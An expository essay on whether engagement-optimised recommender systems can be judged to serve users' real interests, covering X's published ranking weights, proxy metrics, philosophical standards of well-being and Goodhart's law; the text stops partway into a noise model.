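# Whether opaque recommender systems can be assessed for serving people's real interests

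## How a recommender is trained, and the argument that it cannot be assessed

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as posts in a feed, films on a streaming service, products in a shop, news stories or job openings. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces today's recommenders to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s. Most recommenders still rely on patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that".

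Platforms run recommenders because they believe the systems benefit users, the people who make the content, and the platforms themselves. Critics dispute that users benefit. Platforms can easily count the hours a recommender keeps someone watching, but those hours don't measure whether the person is better off. Some critics also argue that, because of how engineers build and train current recommenders, nobody can know whether users are better off.

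### From candidates to a ranked list

A large platform holds far more items than a model could examine in the moment before a feed loads, so engineers split the work into stages. Fast, rough methods first select perhaps one or two thousand candidates. A deep network then uses what the platform knows about the person, the item and the context to estimate how the person would react to each candidate. The network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, governed by a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A formula combines the estimates for each item into one score. The system sorts the items by score and filters out any that are too old, already seen or against the rules.

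The network gets its parameters from records of past behaviour. Each record holds a person, an item the system showed them, and what they did next. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.10 that a certain user will reply to a certain post. The training procedure compares that forecast with what happened and computes a penalty. A standard penalty is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the user replied and 0 if not. Here it is 2.30 if the user replied and 0.11 if not. The procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over a very large number of records. No engineer writes a rule such as "this man likes boat repairs on Sundays". If the finished network contains anything like such a rule, it is spread across the parameters.

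One network commonly makes several forecasts at once, one for each kind of action. Where the platform combines them by a weighted sum, the score of an item is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful line between the two. Predicting a reaction is a forecasting task, whereas setting what the reaction is worth is a judgement by the platform.

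In an invented example, a platform ranks two items, a post that starts a quarrel and a guide to mending a bicycle. It predicts three actions and gives a like and a two-minute stay a weight of 1 each, and a reply a weight of 10.

| | Quarrel | Bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a two-minute stay | 0.10 | 0.50 |
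| Score with reply weight 10 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Score with reply weight 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The quarrel ranks above the guide when the reply weight is 10, but below it if the platform cuts the weight to 4. The order flips at 7.5. The user's habits and the network's forecasts are the same in both cases.

### What platforms have published

Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) gave outsiders an unusually close look at a working system when it published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. According to Li and Gao, each request for a timeline started a search for roughly 1,500 candidate tweets, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model narrowed the pool, and a neural network with several thousand inputs then predicted how the user would engage with the tweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification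 of Divisive Content on Social Media*, count ten kinds of engagement that the April 2023 version predicted, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes.

The release also showed a heavy weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out. The commentary added that Twitter had already changed the weights file once since publishing it, and that platforms often adjust such weights. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, written within days of the release, Messing judged the published code authentic but heavily redacted and incomplete.

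Those weights are now out of date. What a large platform discloses today depends partly on law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling and give vetted researchers access to non-public data that bear on systemic risks. Regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic. The act does not mention source code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that platforms typically comply through structured documentation, audit reports and negotiated access. Compliance is uneven. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

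X has also voluntarily published code. Bekavac and Mayer analysed the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision back from the finished timeline to what produced it. They found a ranking model that predicted 15 kinds of engagement and a score formula with 30 weights. All 30 weights were 0.0 in the published code because X set the working values elsewhere, so an outsider could learn which reactions X predicted but not which of them it rewarded. The running system depended at 13 points on things the release did not contain, including the ranking model itself.

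In January 2026 X released a rebuilt system in which a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, makes the predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. Part of the system infers a user's interests from the last 128 posts that the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. xAI's *X algorithm*, the guide that accompanies the code, still gives the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. In August X published much more code, which, Slashdot reported, included the parameters that weight the different signals. Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, a news report for the German site ComputerBase, adds that the code covers the filters for problematic content. Li and Gao report that the reply weight is now 5.0.

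So an outsider can again see how much a reply counts relative to a like on X. The weights don't show why the network gave a particular post a 0.10 chance of a reply from a particular person rather than 0.01. Other companies are moving towards similar designs. As a sign of this shift, Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

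### Engagement as a proxy metric

All the predicted actions in these examples are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards items. Stray and colleagues list clicks, plays, comments, reshares, purchases and time spent, as well as deliberate signals such as a thumbs-up. Platforms also survey small samples of users and pay people to rate content, but data on behaviour is more plentiful by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has to ask for it.

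A company cannot train a recommender directly on the goal of serving users, because training requires a number calculated from something the company can record. It therefore uses a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that the system is trained to raise in place of the goal. Time spent reading an article is a typical example. Engineers have used it as a proxy for satisfaction, and the two often do go together. But Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly than younger ones, the metric will overstate how satisfied older readers are, whatever they think of the article. Such gaps are common, since most metrics, according to Stray and colleagues, are proxies for what people actually care about.

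A platform that ranks by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want to see. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and Milli and colleagues describe engagement-based ranking as optimising for them.

The proxy enters the system at more than one point. Training a network on past replies only teaches it to predict replies, which doesn't by itself raise engagement. The pressure to raise engagement comes from the score, which ranks the items with the most predicted engagement first, and from the way companies choose between versions of the whole system. They use A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one of two versions. A team might give one group a reply weight of 10 and another a reply weight of 4, wait some weeks, and compare how many people in each group came back. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference too large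 to be luck must come from the change in the weight. The team then ships the version that retained more users. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms use such tests to find the ranking that best retains users. Retention is itself a proxy, because it doesn't measure whether returning did people any good.

Bekavac and Mayer note that parameter values on X can differ between experiment groups. Two users with identical habits may therefore see feeds ranked with different weights at the same time.

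### A feed and a savings default

A recommender produces a list that people choose from. The feed is therefore an example of choice architecture, the setting in which people choose, including which options appear, their order, and which one is the default.

The textbook case is enrolment in a workplace pension, which looks nothing like a feed. An employer can ask new staff to fill in a form if they want to join the plan, or can enrol everyone and ask those who object to fill in a form. The plan and the freedom to stay out of it are the same either way, but enrolment tends to be higher under the second arrangement because people put off paperwork. The employer cannot offer the plan without choosing some default.

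A feed has the same features. It has a default, since X now opens on the "For You" timeline and users have to switch to see the chronological "Following" feed. It also has an order, which matters a great deal. The average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today, while the system that Bekavac and Mayer examined gathered about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opened the timeline. A user could in principle reach the post ranked thousandth, but in practice she will never see it. Here too, the designer cannot avoid choosing an order, because any feed has to put something first.

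Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book popularised the term, define a nudge as a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is a nudge, and so is moving an item to the top of a feed, as long as the items below it remain within reach. Deleting an item from the feed is not a nudge, nor is banning sugary drinks, because both remove an option. A tax on sugary drinks is not a nudge either, because it changes incentives. A nudge does not have to help the person it influences. For example, a shop nudges its customers when it prints a high list price beside the "discounted" one.

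Whoever sets up automatic enrolment can say why it should work and whom it should benefit, and anyone who doubts the reasoning can argue with it. A feed differs greatly, because no human chose, or had a reason for, the order in which any one person sees things. Its engineers choose which actions to predict and how to weight them, and the trained network then produces a separate arrangement for each of many millions of people.

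### The argument

The case against assessment starts from that difference. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. A recommender is trained to raise a proxy metric, and the proxy is not the same thing as the interests of the people who use the recommender.
2. Optimisation drives the proxy away from those interests.
3. Nobody can read, in the trained network, why it chose a given item for a given person.
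4. Without that reason, nobody can tell whether the choice serves the person.
5. So nobody can assess the system, and nobody can correct it.

Step 1 describes how recommenders are trained and selected. It leaves "interests" undefined, and the critic means the step to hold whether interests are pleasure, the satisfaction of considered wishes or something else.

In step 2, the critic makes the stronger claim that a proxy becomes a worse guide because the system optimizes for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A proxy can be imperfect and still be a decent guide, as exam marks are to what pupils know. In the invented example, replies might be a fair sign of interest on a platform that only counts them. But once the platform ranks by expected replies, it will promote whatever draws them, including quarrels, and replies will keep rising while their link to interest weakens.

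Step 3 concerns opacity. A system is opaque to someone who cannot know or follow the reasons for its outputs. A company can make a system opaque by keeping its code secret, but the critic means opacity that would remain even if everything were published. An engineer who could see every parameter would still find only a vast array of numbers, none of which stands for a reason. Stray and colleagues similarly note that when a recommender models a user's unobserved state over time, the network's internal values may correspond to satisfaction or frustration, but people find them hard to interpret.

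Step 4 moves the argument from explanation to evaluation. If a financial adviser recommends a fund and will not say why, the client cannot tell whether the advice suits her or earns the adviser a commission. This matters most when she has no other way to check. With a recommender, the obvious other way is to look at the engagement figures and see that users seem to like what they get. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to rule this out. The critic argues that the system would produce high engagement whether or not it served users' real interests. The half of step 5 about correction follows, since someone who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one does not know which way to adjust the weights.

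Even people who build these systems and don't object to them see a similar difficulty. In an online discussion of why recommenders are not already aligned with their users, an engineer on Netflix's recommender admitted to not knowing what the question meant, and asked how anyone would measure how well a recommender is aligned with what is good for its users. The engineer was certain that people prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, and thought the systems were already aligned in this basic sense. Beyond that, the engineer argued, no one could tell whether a change was progress without a way to measure alignment.

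Each obvious way to measure users' real interests had a flaw. Few users give ratings. People say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality shows about crime. The engineer also asked whether, if Netflix followed people's stated wishes and more of them cancelled their subscriptions as a result, it should conclude that they truly wanted to be without Netflix. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than hours viewed, so the engineer reasoned that it should in theory be aligned with its customers' interests to the extent that their own spending is.

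Another participant doubted even the comparison with random selection. This participant had tried to switch off YouTube's recommendations because the recommendations kept them on the site longer than they wanted. They proposed a minimal test, that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off with it than without it. This test still requires a definition of "better off". The engineer had the same kind of problem, and a fully readable network would not have solved it, because a list of the network's reasons does not include a standard for judging them.

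## What counts as a person's real interests

The Netflix engineer wanted a way to tell whether a change to a recommender was progress. Any such test needs a standard for a person's real interests, and the standards that philosophers and economists have proposed sometimes give different results. Three hypothetical viewers illustrate the differences.

Marta opens a video app at nine in the evening, meaning to watch for an hour. She stops at midnight, and the next morning she wishes she had stopped at ten. Tom watches from nine to midnight most nights and doesn't regret it. He sleeps badly and is tired during the day, but he has never considered that watching late might be the cause. Ines says she wants documentaries. She saves them to her list and sometimes starts one, but she has never finished one, while she does finish reality shows about crime.

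### What people do and what they say

A person reveals a preference for A over B when she chooses A while B is also available. As an account of real interests, revealed preference is the view that she is better off with whatever she would choose. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, sets out three premises behind this view, which is standard in economics: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and we act on those preferences when we choose. The view is attractive in practice because an economist who wants to know whether a salad is better for someone than a sandwich can ask the factual question of which one she would pick.

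The evidence is a record of a person's choices, which must include the other options they had. If Ines picks a crime show over a documentary on the same screen, she reveals a preference between them, but nothing about a film that wasn't shown. One person's choices can also conflict. For example, Marta might keep watching at ten and again at eleven, then choose to install a timer that locks the app at ten.

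Psychologists have found many conflicts like this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked at what price they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. In another study, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The hour of choosing is a poor reason to prefer one snack to another, but as Infante and colleagues point out, that doesn't settle whether the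 healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

Ines may be in a similar position if she saves documentaries at lunchtime and decides what to watch at ten at night.

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and the evidence for it is surveys, ratings and settings. If stated preferences are the standard of real interests, a person is better off when she gets what she says she wants. A recommender that followed this standard would show Ines documentaries. But she may answer as the person she would like to be, or misjudge what she will feel like watching after work. Bernheim adds that answering a survey is itself a choice, but only a choice about what to say. Ines can tick "documentaries" without giving up an evening to watch one.

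The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues examine, treats a person's preferences as evidence of her well-being, but denies that well-being consists in satisfying them. He thinks they are often good evidence, because people usually have sensible beliefs about what will be good for them and choose with that in mind. An assessor can therefore use viewing records and survey answers without equating well-being with getting what one prefers, but she has to ask when this evidence is reliable. Hausman would rely on preferences that are self-interested, well informed and undistorted.

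### What a fully informed self would advise

On an informed-preference account, a person's good is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The best-known version is Peter Railton's, from 1986. Railton imagines an informed self, a version of the person who has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The person's good is what her informed self would want her to want if it were about to take her place. In Railton's example, a homesick traveller, ill in a foreign country, craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so his informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

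The phrase "want her to want" is necessary to the account because a fully informed Ines might not want for herself what she wants for the actual Ines. The informed Ines would have no use for a documentary, because she would already know everything in it, but she might still want the actual Ines to watch one.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that the adviser may be impossible. To compare Ines's possible lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. If the adviser lived through them one after another, her memory of the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each before starting the next, she would have to recover all the memories at the end and weigh them together, and there may be no single point of view from which she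 could judge them all fairly.

Connie Rosati's objection, published the following year, concerns the adviser's authority. Absorbing that much information would change a person a great deal, perhaps including her temperament and what moves her. Ines could reasonably ask why this changed person's wishes should determine what is good for her. How the adviser reacts to the facts also depends on her character, so "full information" alone doesn't determine what she would recommend.

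These objections damage the account as a definition of the good, but they do less harm to a modest use of it. Nobody can consult Tom's ideal adviser, and a simple test doesn't require imagining one who knows everything. Someone can tell Tom that late viewing may be reducing his sleep, let him try a week without it, and see what he then chooses. If he then begins to stop watching at eleven, his earlier choice rested on ignorance of a particular fact.

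### Feeling good and living well

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare depends only on how her experiences feel. In a simple version, welfare is the sum of how good or bad each moment feels. The most direct evidence of these feelings comes from experience sampling, in which researchers contact people at intervals, often by phone, and ask how they feel right now.

Tom's example shows that this standard can contradict a person's own verdict. Suppose, in invented units, that each of the two hours after ten o'clock is worth 2 points to him, a gain of 4. If tiredness then lowers his mood by half a point in each of the next day's 14 waking hours, he loses 7. He ends up 3 points worse off without noticing a loss, because a slightly low mood in the afternoon doesn't remind him of the night before.

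But the sum assumes that every moment counts equally. Bernheim objects that sampling people's moods reveals only their momentary feelings, not how they would weigh one moment against another. He also doubts that questions about happiness capture everything people care about. A woman at a party says that she would be happier drinking wine than soda, but takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her choice is not a mistake, because "happier" covers only part of what matters to her. The same is true of someone who trains for years in a sport she no longer enjoys, to find out how good she can get.

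Objective-good accounts hold that some things make a person's life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, friendship and achievement. An assessor who accepts such a list can measure some of its items directly, such as by recording how long users sleep or testing what they have learned. On these accounts, damage to a user's health is a harm even if the user doesn't regret it.

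The list doesn't include weights for comparing one good with another. When Ines spends an evening watching crime shows, she gives up some knowledge but may get the rest she needs, and the list doesn't specify how much of one makes up for the other. Bernheim argues that when a person understands the consequences of her choice, an analyst who disagrees with her only has a different opinion about what makes a good life, and no objective reason to prefer his own. That seems right for Ines's evenings, but it is less convincing for a life that is painful, brutal and short, which nearly everyone would call bad whatever the person had chosen.

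### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, as Sunstein restates it in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, is that they should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen.

The comparison works less well when the driver keeps changing the destination. At nine Marta judges that an hour is enough, but at eleven she is content to go on, and in the morning she judges that she should have stopped at ten. All three judgements are her own, and the slogan gives no way to choose among them.

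By morning she knows how the evening turned out, which is a reason to favour her judgement then. But Bernheim argues that relying on regret arbitrarily favours the view after the event over the view before it. Later judgements can also be distorted, because in the morning she is still tired but no longer feels the pleasure. Nor does hindsight always favour restraint, since people near death tend to regret having worked too hard. Going with whichever view she holds most often doesn't help much either, because two judgements that agree can both be wrong.

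In their 2008 book, Thaler and Sunstein themselves set aside all the actual judgements and call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to Railton's, and it also requires evidence that Marta's self-control failed. Opponents of paternalism, whose position Sunstein describes in the same essay, reply that outsiders too readily see a bias where people may just like brownies and fudge.

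Sunstein has also defended a more guarded rule, that outsiders should presume a person is the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. To apply this rule, he suggests finding out what people choose when they are informed, choose actively, are free of biases such as undue weight on the present, and have the whole decision in view. The condition of active choice matters for video apps, because letting the next episode start by itself does not show that a person would have pressed "play".

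Sunstein thinks even an informed and unbiased judgement can be set aside on welfare grounds. People can choose ends that make their lives go worse, for example by leading to early death or serious illness, with nothing gained that comes close to making up for it on any plausible account of welfare. He urges great caution, because reasonable people care about different things and weigh them differently. If Tom knew why he was tired and accepted it, his tiredness would hardly be grounds for setting aside his judgement, though it might be if the lost sleep were slowly making him seriously ill.

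Sunstein also points out that people make choices about whether to choose, and many would sometimes rather not. A person who opens a feed after a long day may not want to decide what to watch. So passive viewing is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong, and an app that made her pick every video could be worse by her own standards.

### The gap between the actual and the considered choice

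Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) are dissatisfied with nudging for a related reason in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. Automatic enrolment in a pension raises savings, but it leaves workers less money for other things. If a worker saves more by visiting her ageing parents less often, the savings figures cannot show whether she is better off. Ludwig and colleagues want a standard that allows for both people's mistakes and their different preferences.

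They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for considered moral judgements, and apply it to decisions in general. A person is at reflective equilibrium when she chooses what she would have chosen had she carefully processed all the information available at the time. What she would choose in that way is her reflective preference. In their notation, D(X) is the choice a person actually makes and D\*(X) is the considered choice, where X stands for her preferences and circumstances. The error is the difference:

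ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

If Marta watched for three hours and would on reflection have watched for one, her error is +2 hours. For a choice between doing something and not doing it, D can be 1 or 0. Two films can't be subtracted from each other, so for a choice between them the error is just a mismatch.

The definition is less demanding than Railton's. It requires only information that the person could feasibly have had at the time, so neither later events nor later changes in her preferences turn a good decision into a bad one. This limits what Marta's regret can show, because at nine o'clock she could have foreseen that she would be tired in the morning, but perhaps not that the last video would be dull. The definition also doesn't require Marta to deliberate, as long as she ends up with what she would have chosen if she had.

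Ludwig and colleagues use the error term to show what three familiar approaches take for granted.

- Those who defer fully to revealed preference assume that ε is zero, or close enough to zero to leave people alone.
- Those who nudge assume that ε has the same sign for everybody. A softer version assumes that its average sign is known and its size large, and accepts that some people will end up worse off.
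- Those who build ordinary recommenders assume that the expected value of ε is zero once the system has taken account of the features of the person and the choice. People choose correctly apart from noise, so a good prediction of what someone will choose is also a good recommendation.

A reminder to stop after an hour is a nudge that suits Marta but not a man at home with a broken leg who watches for half an hour out of guilt and would, on reflection, have watched for two. His error is −1.5 hours, meaning he watches too little, and the reminder pushes him further the wrong way. Ludwig and colleagues similarly point out that screen time may be worth cutting on average, but not when someone is using it to check that she receives all the benefits she is entitled to.

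The assumption about recommenders fails in a different way, because viewers can all make mistakes in the same direction. If viewers with Marta's profile watch for 2.5, 3 and 3.5 hours, but each would on reflection watch for one, their average is 3 hours. More data of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 1, because a larger sample cancels out only random errors. Ludwig and colleagues warn that a system which predicts people's mistakes more accurately may amplify them.

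Ludwig and colleagues' favourite example of the alternative is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme in which workers could meet a financial consultant and commit part of their future pay rises to saving. Of 315 employees, 286 were interested in the help. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. A single default could not have matched all of those decisions. The figures don't prove that each worker's decision was her considered choice. Ludwig and colleagues accept that reflective equilibrium still needs a good measure, and tentatively propose checking whether people keep to a decision when they are given new suggestions and framings.

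### Whether there is a considered choice to find

Calculating the error term requires a D\* to subtract. Infante, Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that careful thought would always produce one. They criticize "preference purification", which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. They argue that it pictures a human being as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and ordinary psychology only gets in its way. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

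Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently on the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may not know which is better for him overall, because there may be no formula that combines health and enjoyment into a single ranking. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he will still feel drawn to the more prominent item, as Joe does, and he can take it without making an error in reasoning. So his choice, like Joe's, may depend on how the counter is laid out.

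Requiring a truly rational person to rank the two would not show what Joe wanted all along, because SuperReasoner could satisfy the requirement by making up a ranking.

Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique of attempts to ascribe hidden, well-ordered preferences to people whose behaviour shows none. For example, Ines might still choose documentaries at lunchtime and crime shows at night even if she were perfectly informed and attentive. If so, she has no underlying preference between the two for a recommender to discover, however much data it collects.

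Infante and colleagues do accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers don't buy from the cheapest company. It seems safe to say they would rather pay less. Unlike the cake and the fruit, these offers have an objective ranking, by price.

Hausman defended purification in a comment on the critique, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded in *On the Econ within* that his defence also relied on an inner rational agent. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2025) still holds that the prominence of a dish should not affect whether people choose it, and says that he recognises such foibles in himself when he thinks of times he has eaten too much. That is a fair appeal to experience, because most people have done something that they thought, even at the time, they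 had reason not to do.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, proposes to do without the inner agent by distinguishing two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how well someone reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purification only requires structural rationality, we can ask what Ines would want if her wishes were consistent, without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her. But there may be more than one way to make her wishes consistent. She could give up the documentaries or the crime shows, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

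Bernheim concedes more to the critics but still keeps a usable standard. He agrees that "true preferences" are a fiction if taken literally. On his view, people weigh the many parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights can vary with the setting. He would still defer to people's choices, except where a person misunderstood what she was choosing.

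Bernheim gives the example of Norma, who picks between two closed boxes. The red box holds apples and the yellow box holds pears, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow one holds bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she picks the yellow box. Her judgement about fruit is fine. Bernheim calls it direct because it concerns what she cares about for its own sake. Her judgement about the boxes is indirect, because they are only a means to fruit, and it is mistaken. For Bernheim, a choice is a mistake if the person misread her options given the information she had, and would have picked another available option had she not misread them.

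After setting the mistakes aside, Bernheim allows the remaining choices to conflict. He counts one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. If she values an object at anything from $3 to $5 depending on how she is asked, he concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, later answered Sugden's criticisms and pointed to limits in Sugden's alternative, which judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without considering their preferences.

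Sunstein is not convinced that direct judgements can be distinguished from indirect ones. Norma probably wants an apple because it tastes good or is healthy, so her choice of fruit is also a means to an end, and she could be wrong about whether it serves that end. Similarly, Ines might want documentaries for their own sake, to be well informed, or because she thinks she ought to. An assessor would have to decide which of these to treat as her end before calling anything a mistake.

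Even so, the error term remains useful in many ways if we express it as a range. Suppose that on reflection Marta would choose anything between one and two hours, depending on how the question came up. Her error then lies between +1 and +2 hours. Its exact size is undefined, but she watched too long whichever value in the range we use. With Ines the range covers both answers, so nobody can say in which direction the error lies, or whether there is one.

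### Where the standards agree

The table applies each standard to the three viewers. Most of the entries depend on a fact that the descriptions leave open.

| Standard | Was three hours too long for Marta? | Was three hours too long for Tom? | Would Ines be better off with more documentaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | No, going by the viewing record; a timer she set herself would count against it | No | No, because she picks and finishes crime shows |
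| Stated preference | Yes | No, because he has no complaint | Yes |
| Informed preference | Yes, if her informed self would want her to stop earlier | Yes, if he would stop earlier knowing what it does to his sleep | Yes, if she would still want them knowing how she would spend the evening |
| Felt happiness | Yes, if the later hours felt worse than what they displaced, the next day included | Yes, if the tired days outweigh the pleasant nights | No, if she enjoys crime shows more |
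| Objective goods | Yes, if she lost sleep or something else of more value | Yes, as far as his health goes | Yes, as far as knowledge goes, if she watches them |
| As judged by themselves | Yes before and after, no during | No, unless the judgement must be an informed one | Yes when she saves them, no when she watches |
| Reflective equilibrium | Yes, if her considered choice was shorter | Yes, if he could have known the cause and would have stopped | Unclear, and perhaps there is no answer |
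| Bernheim's choice-based standard | Yes, if she misread the choice, for instance by expecting to stop after one more clip; otherwise no verdict | Yes, if he misread the cost and would otherwise have stopped | No verdict if she understood her options each time |

The standards in Tom's column seem to disagree, but much of the disagreement would disappear if he learned why he is tired, started stopping at eleven and felt better for it. His informed choice, mood, health, own judgement and even viewing record would then all favour the shorter evening. We could conclude that the old pattern served him badly without deciding whether welfare consists in pleasure or in health. If he instead learns about the sleep and carries on anyway, the disagreement is lasting. By the preference-based standards, he is living as he wants to. On an objective-good account, his health still counts against the viewing,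 while under Sunstein's presumption he would be left alone unless the harm were grave.

For Marta, too, agreement depends on facts about her evening. If she would have accepted a limit at nine, enjoyed little after ten and was short of sleep the next day, nearly everything in her column favours stopping earlier. The only exception is her viewing record, which should count for little if she would have chosen differently after considering the whole evening. The conclusion would be less certain if she had loved every minute and felt bad afterwards only because she thinks watching videos is a waste of time.

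Ines's column stays divided on the main question, and more facts may not help. Bernheim cautions that if an economist claims a man who never orders salad secretly prefers it and is ruled by habit, one should ask whether he would order it in any setting. If he would not, the economist probably invented the preference. So it matters a good deal whether Ines ever finishes a documentary on a train or on a Sunday afternoon. If she does, a recommender could offer her documentaries at those times and keep her crime shows at night, and she would get more of what she says she wants without losing anything she enjoys.

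The standards in the table agree most widely about misleading titles. When someone clicks on a headline promising an interview that the video doesn't contain, she is in the same position as Norma with the yellow box. She didn't want the video, didn't enjoy it, learned nothing from it and wouldn't have clicked had she known. If she leaves after ten seconds, her behaviour confirms this. A system that counts only clicks records a success even though the recommendation fails every standard in the table.

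Bernheim's rule for conflicting choices suggests a similar rule for conflicting theories. One arrangement of a feed is better for a person than another if it does at least as well by every theory the assessor takes seriously, and better by at least one. This gives an incomplete ranking. An assessor could use it to condemn misleading titles and, given the right facts, Marta's and Tom's late hours, but not to tell Ines how to divide an ordinary evening between a film about glaciers and a programme about a kidnapping. The rule also takes each person's preferences as given, although a recommender may have helped shape them.

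## How the optimised metric comes apart from the goal

A misleading title can get clicks even though it fails every standard of real interests. Such cases don't establish step 2 of the argument, which is that optimising for clicks makes them a worse guide to those interests. Whether optimising has this effect depends on how the metric relates to the goal, and a few simple models show which relations produce it. In these models, "value" means how much an item benefits the person who sees it, by whichever standard the assessor accepts.

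The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. People now usually shorten this to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens, or whether users merely benefit less or are actually harmed.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

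Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Similarly, the video with the longest average watch time may rank first partly because some viewers fell asleep while it was playing.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Among people who spend up to forty minutes a day on an app, those who stay longer may well enjoy it more. That pattern may not hold for someone who spends nine hours a day there, who may be lonely or unable to sleep. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation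 gets stronger.

A proxy can correlate with a goal only because a third factor causes both. Raising the proxy then doesn't advance the goal, a failure called causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the networks that score a language model's answers during training, gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length will produce longer answers that are no better. On a social network, friendship might lead people both to comment more on close friends' posts and to enjoy them more. A platform that nudges people to comment on strangers' posts then gets more comments without making those posts more enjoyable.

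The fourth mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. For example, a video maker who learns that replies count heavily can make a deliberate mistake so that viewers reply to correct it.

### Noise shrinks the gain without reversing it

Since no proxy is perfect, every platform faces the regressional kind. Suppose a platform scores 10,000 videos for a user and shows her the one with the highest score. Each score P is the sum of the video's value V and some noise N:

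P = V + N

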